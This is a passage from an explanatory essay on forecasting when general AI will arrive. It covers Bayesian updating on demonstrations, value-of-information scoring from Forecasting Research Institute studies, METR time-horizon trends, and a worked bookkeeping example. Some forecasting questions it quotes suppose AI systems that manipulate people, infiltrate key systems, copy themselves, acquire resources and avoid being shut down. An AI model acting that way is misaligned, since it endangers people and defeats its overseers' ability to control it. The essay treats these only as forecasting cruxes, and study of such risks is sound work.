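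Smaller revisions in April would have made at least the doubling-time estimates worse, judging by METR's November figure of 3.6 months. Kokotajlo moved 1.5 months towards that figure and needed to move 1.9 to reach it, while Lifland needed to move almost twice as far as he did. Growth may also have sped up after April, in which case their estimates were better than this comparison suggests. The small August revision looks insufficient from November, since the group soon saw something it had considered very unlikely.

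Whether the large revision in November was right depends on how much to trust METR's estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a fast world, where a reading of 1.7 or more has a 30% probability, and a 90% chance to a slow world, where it has a 1% probability. The overall probability of such a reading is about 4%. If it appears, the forecaster should raise the probability of the fast world from 10% to 77%, so a small revision would be a mistake.

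But METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and its figure for AI's share of the acceleration was only a guess. If such a rough method would produce a reading of 1.7 or more one time in ten even in the slow world, the probability of the fast world should rise only to 25%. The reading is equally striking in both calculations, so the difference between the forecasts comes from how reliable it is assumed to be.

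Lifland and colleagues compared several other methods, most of which put the milestone between early 2027 and mid-2028. Some of those methods use METR's estimate and others use Anthropic's reports about its own work, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent methods would be. The team published quickly and said that the modelling might contain errors.

The shared direction of the three revisions is weaker evidence than it seems. If each had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone the same way a quarter of the time. The April post's subtitle says that the group had promised to revise "in both directions", apparently because an earlier revision had made its dates later. The passage of time doesn't explain the drift toward earlier dates, because a median date should slowly move later while the milestone hasn't arrived. More likely, AI surprised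 the group each time by improving faster than the group's model allowed.

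## Deciding in advance which results should change a forecast

The AI Futures Project knew in November 2026 that it had been badly surprised, because Kokotajlo had earlier put the chance of such a large speed-up at less than 4%. Without that number, the group might have felt that it had half expected the speed-up. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they remember having thought it more likely than they did.

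Hindsight bias especially distorts likelihood ratios. If a result seems inevitable in retrospect, it seems probable under every hypothesis, so the estimated ratio moves towards 1.

Choosing likelihoods after seeing the result also lets a forecaster favour one side without noticing. In the first example, a success should raise a 20% forecast to 27%, and a failure should lower it to 6%. Suppose a forecaster who waits for the result goes up to 27% after a success, but after a failure decides that the trial was premature and hardly counts, and only drops to 19%. Either decision would sound reasonable on the day. But the two posteriors, weighted by the chance of each result, now average 24.5%, so merely holding a demonstration would raise this person's forecast by more than four points on average.

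Writing the numbers down first prevents this if the forecaster also writes down what will count as success. Otherwise a sceptic who said that AI would never do real accounting can watch it do some and then dismiss the result by saying that bookkeeping was always mechanical. Enthusiasts can explain away a failure in the same way.

### How much an answer is worth

Doing this for every demonstration would take too long, so a forecaster needs a way to choose among them. The *value of information* of a question is the expected size of the change in a forecast once the question resolves. The definition ignores the direction of the change because a consistent forecaster's expected rises and falls always cancel out. In the example above, the forecast rises by 7 points with probability 0.66 or falls by 14 with probability 0.34, an average move of nearly 10 points.

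The Forecasting Research Institute measures the change with logarithms instead of percentage points. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, explain that many of their forecasters gave very low probabilities, and that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. For a forecast that moves from *p* to *q*, the distance is

$$D(q, p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

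This is zero if the forecast doesn't move, and it grows as *q* gets further from *p*. If *U* is the distant event and *C* is the answer "yes" to the nearer question, then

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U|C),\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not } C),\,P(U)\big)$$

The raw number is hard to interpret on its own, so the institute divides it by the value of a question that would settle *U* completely. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should remove, on average. The table shows this share for a 20% forecast of general AI, using three results from earlier examples and one invented shock.

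| Result | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstration above succeeds | 66% | 27% | 6% | 8% |
| A prototype works by a method that sceptics say can't work | 8% | 71% | 15% | 12% |
| The first score on a new benchmark is very low | 95% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| A shocking breakthrough happens | 1% | 90% | 19% | 2% |

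A shocking breakthrough would change the forecast most, but it's so unlikely that watching for one is less useful than watching an ordinary demonstration. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately. They call a question a "crux" if it scores well once its probability is taken into account.

By the institute's standards, even a question that removes about 2% of a person's uncertainty is respectable. Rosenberg and colleagues call one such question relatively valuable. In their example, a person whose forecast is 20% sees a 35% chance of some development. The forecast would rise to 28% if the development happened and fall to about 16% if it didn't.

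A question can separate two forecasters only if they expect different answers or would draw different conclusions from the same answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project with Ege Erdil, who has argued that general AI is decades away. People can disagree about when general AI will arrive and still expect the same benchmark scores, because one of them may think benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress toward it. In that case, no score can show which of them is right, and they would do better to ask about real work.

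### Questions drawn from expert interviews

The institute has tried two ways of finding valuable questions, both in studies of the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. The studies weren't designed to forecast when general AI will arrive, so someone forecasting that date can use their methods but not their lists of questions.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date such as 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The person picked the best one, said how much it would change their probability, and did the same for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a chain of events marked with how much each would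 change the final probability.

The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 questions with exact tests. The tests need to be exact because people will argue about whether "major progress" in some field has happened. One question asked whether developers would have to try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost more than $5 million, after it did one of several listed things, such as infiltrating key systems or manipulating people.

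Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how each would change their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 scored as more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative on average, but that gap could have been due to chance.

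The best interview question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by 6.3%. The best popular question was whether OpenAI would announce a solution to aligning superintelligence, and it reduced their uncertainty by less than 0.3%.

Eight people is a very small sample, and all of them doubted that AI was likely to cause extinction. When McCaslin and colleagues put questions to 11 experts who were worried about it, some of the rankings nearly reversed. A popular question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.1% among the superforecasters and 4.2% among the experts. A question's value therefore depends on who is asking it, and one forecaster's list of cruxes may be useless to another who reasons differently. The scores also measure how far people expect to revise their forecasts, which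 may differ from how far they actually will.

Many of the first answers were mathematically impossible. For example, someone might give general AI a 20% chance, give a milestone a 40% chance, and say that reaching the milestone would raise their forecast for general AI to 60%. That implies a 24% chance (40% of 60%) that both happen, which can't be higher than the 20% chance that general AI happens at all. Forecasters can catch this error by multiplying the chance of the milestone by the forecast it would lead to, and checking that the product is no higher than today's forecast.

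### Eight weeks of argument

For the other study, in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who thought that AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were seriously concerned about it. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The institute calls this an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together to find out what evidence would change each of their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant 31, including video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

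Neither side moved far. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, not to anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, since each side could describe the other's best arguments fairly well.

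Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the much larger tournament of 2022 also left both sides roughly where they started, despite four months of discussion and rewards for good arguments. Beliefs change somewhat more often when scholars run joint experiments with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

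The two groups did name cruxes for 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and would have raised their forecast of the overall risk from about 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The concerned group gave it 25%, and years without such a finding would have reassured them a little. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned forecaster only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

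It would be surprising if one question could do much more than that. If two people agreed on what an answer would mean and roughly how likely it was, they would already disagree less. The limit on expected rises also applies, since someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%.

Other questions turned out to have little or no value. Learning whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 was worth nothing to the median person in either group, although people often discuss such growth as a warning sign. Both groups thought it likely that AI would be writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug by 2030, and learning the answer was worth less than 0.5% to the concerned group and nothing to the sceptics.

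Another question asked whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%, and AI did it in September 2026 with the Navier–Stokes problem. By the numbers they gave in 2023, the news should hardly have moved either group. The concerned group's median risk was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% and 0.10%. A participant who is now much more frightened because of Navier–Stokes should be able to say what they overlooked in 2023. Without the written numbers, nobody would know there was anything to explain. (For somebody forecasting when general AI will arrive, the same result could reasonably have counted for much more.)

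### What AI researchers said would change their minds

AI researchers have named milestones that are more closely related to general AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked each researcher what evidence would change their mind about whether AI would automate AI research. Automating AI research is a narrower achievement than general AI, though it could bring general AI sooner.

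Coding came up most often. A professor in China wanted to see an AI system write 10,000 lines of code, all correct, because that would be enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library researchers use to build neural networks. A PhD student wanted to see a system propose a new way of refining trained models and show that it worked on a model with 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a nonprofit would have been impressed by a system that trained a 7-billion-parameter model almost entirely by itself, even if not reliably. Others would watch for a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, or for companies keeping their best models to themselves.

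Several researchers mentioned METR's time horizon, and one from a leading AI company picked out 40 hours, a working week, as the length to watch. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 40 hours about two months later.

That researcher's forecast probably shouldn't change much when models reach 40 hours. In 2025 the researcher assumed a doubling every four months and guessed that 40 hours was about five doublings away, which works out at spring 2027. A milestone that arrives roughly on schedule mostly confirms what the forecast already assumed. It would have been bigger news if models had reached 40 hours in early 2026, or if they were still at two hours.

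A milestone is therefore useful to a forecaster only if it has a date and a probability. Most of the milestones in the interviews had neither. They show what the researchers consider important, but a reader can't calculate a likelihood ratio from them.

Wording a milestone exactly can also make it less relevant. Everyone can agree on whether 10,000 lines of code are correct, but an AI system could write them and still be unable to tell which experiment to run next. A forecasting researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed described the same problem with proposed limits on AI, saying that the more concrete a limit is, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. It still seems better to accept an exact test that measures slightly the wrong thing, and give it a modest likelihood ratio, than to wait for a perfect one whose result people will dispute.

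### One demonstration from start to finish

Suppose a developer announces that its system will keep the books for three months, without help, at a company it has never worked with. An outside auditor will check the accounts at the end. The forecaster writes down that success means nobody stepped in and the accounts have no more errors than the previous year's, and that a cancelled trial will count as no result.

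Next, the forecaster sets a prior. Evidence can bear on whether general AI will arrive without bearing much on when, so the forecaster spreads the probability over dates, with 20% by 2030, 30% from 2031 to 2045, and 50% later or never.

The forecaster then estimates how likely the trial is to succeed in each of these futures. If general AI is coming by 2030, today's systems should already be good at this sort of work, so the forecaster says 0.6. For the middle period they say 0.4. For the last they say 0.3, because an AI system might well keep accounts decades before it can do everything else.

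Multiplying each prior by its chance of success gives 0.12, 0.12 and 0.15, which add up to 0.39, the overall chance of success. Dividing each product by 0.39 gives the forecast after a success, and the same steps with the chances of failure give the other column.

| General AI arrives | Prior | Chance that the trial succeeds | Forecast after success | Forecast after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
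| By 2030 | 20% | 0.6 | 31% | 13% |
| 2031 to 2045 | 30% | 0.4 | 31% | 30% |
| Later or never | 50% | 0.3 | 38% | 57% |

Before the trial, the forecaster should check whether they would accept the forecasts in both columns. If 13% after a failure seems far too low, the 0.6 is probably too high, and they can still honestly change it.

The probability of the middle period hardly changes, because the chance of success in that case, 0.4, is almost the same as the overall chance. A success mainly shifts probability from the distant future to the next few years. Even so, the trial should remove less than 3% of the forecaster's uncertainty about the date.

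All the inputs are guesses, so the next table changes one at a time, holding the rest fixed, to show which ones matter. When the prior for 2030 changes, the prior for "later or never" changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Input | Changed from | Changed to | Forecast for "by 2030" after success (31% originally) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for "by 2030" | 20% | 10% or 30% | 17% or 43% |
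| Chance of success if "by 2030" | 0.6 | 0.4 or 0.8 | 23% or 37% |
| Chance of success if "2031 to 2045" | 0.4 | 0.2 or 0.6 | 36% or 27% |
| Chance of success if "later or never" | 0.3 | 0.1 or 0.5 | 41% or 24% |

The prior matters most. The most important likelihood is the chance that the trial succeeds if general AI is still decades away, a scenario that has half of the prior probability. People tend to spend the least time on this likelihood because it means imagining a success that general AI doesn't soon follow.

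Halving all three likelihoods would make no difference after a success, because only their ratios count. After a failure, the forecast for 2030 would drop to 17% instead of 13%, because an expected failure is weaker evidence.

These likelihoods apply to a single trial announced in advance. If the developer had instead tried five companies in private and published the best result, the chances of getting at least one success would be about 0.99, 0.92 and 0.83, and the forecast for 2030 would rise only to 22%.

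### Three showings from one system

A developer with a good system usually gives more than one demonstration. Suppose it gives three in a month, and each would have a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. A forecaster who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 8, which raises a 20% forecast of general AI to 67%. If all three depend on the same underlying ability, they amount to one piece of evidence, so the odds only double and the forecast rises to 33%.

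The right answer is usually somewhere in between. To find it, the forecaster can estimate how likely each later showing is, *given that the earlier ones worked*, if general AI is coming and if it isn't. Suppose these estimates are 0.9 and 0.8 for the second showing, and 0.95 and 0.9 for the third. The ratios for the three showings are then 2, about 1.13 and about 1.06, and the forecast reaches 37%.

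Few people decide in advance how combinations of results should change their forecasts, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and ten have 1,024. In its summary of the 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute says that the study's cruxes are presumably not independent, but that it doesn't know how strongly they are correlated or how people would revise their forecasts if several came true together. McCaslin and colleagues did ask their superforecasters about combinations of answers to four questions.

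A rough rule is to count separate systems rather than demonstrations. If another company's system, trained by a different method, passed the same trial, a forecaster could apply something closer to a full ratio of 2. Three news stories about the first trial would not justify any further update.

### Where the procedure can fail

One objection is that the arithmetic makes guesses look more reliable than they are, and the 2023 study offers some evidence of this. Rosenberg and colleagues asked twice how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned group's median answer was 37% when people spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. Without the disasters, the median was about 23% both times. The disasters therefore raised the estimated risk in the quick answers but lowered it in the slower ones,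 perhaps because they would frighten governments into acting. Some of the difference may come from who answered each time, but the second digit of an estimate like this is still unreliable.

A forecaster can check some of the guesses. The 39% overall chance of success is itself a forecast that resolves in three months. Someone who makes 20 such forecasts, expects about eight successes and sees 15 has been giving likelihoods that are too low. This doesn't show which of the likelihoods was wrong, but it's more feedback than forecasters of general AI usually get.

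Results that the forecaster didn't plan for are harder to handle. The bookkeeping system might pass by copying last year's accounts, or the auditor might find that it had invented a better method of accounting. One partial remedy is to distrust the calculation whenever the result was very unlikely in every future on the list. If the result had a probability of 0.02 with general AI by 2030 and 0.01 in each of the other two futures, the rule raises the forecast from 20% to 33%. But the overall chance of that result was only 1.2%, so it's quite possible that the forecaster has misunderstood the technology. In that case the forecaster should start again with a new list of hypotheses and say so openly, because rewriting the list after every disappointment is another way of moving the goalposts.

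In the 2022 tournament, simply extending the current trend did better than individual forecasters, so a forecaster predicting next year's benchmark score should probably do the same. But general AI has no series of past arrivals to extend, so somebody still has to judge how a given score bears on its arrival. The two methods fit together fairly well, because a forecaster can use the trend to estimate the overall chance of a result and the likelihoods to work out how much that result should change the forecast.

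We don't know whether people who plan their revisions this way make better forecasts of general AI. McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to their forecasters as the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they revise by the amounts they predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute also hopes to learn from its own 2030 questions whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks. An individual can run a smaller version of the first test much sooner, by writing down before the next big demonstration what they would forecast after either outcome, then comparing that with the forecast they want to give afterwards.
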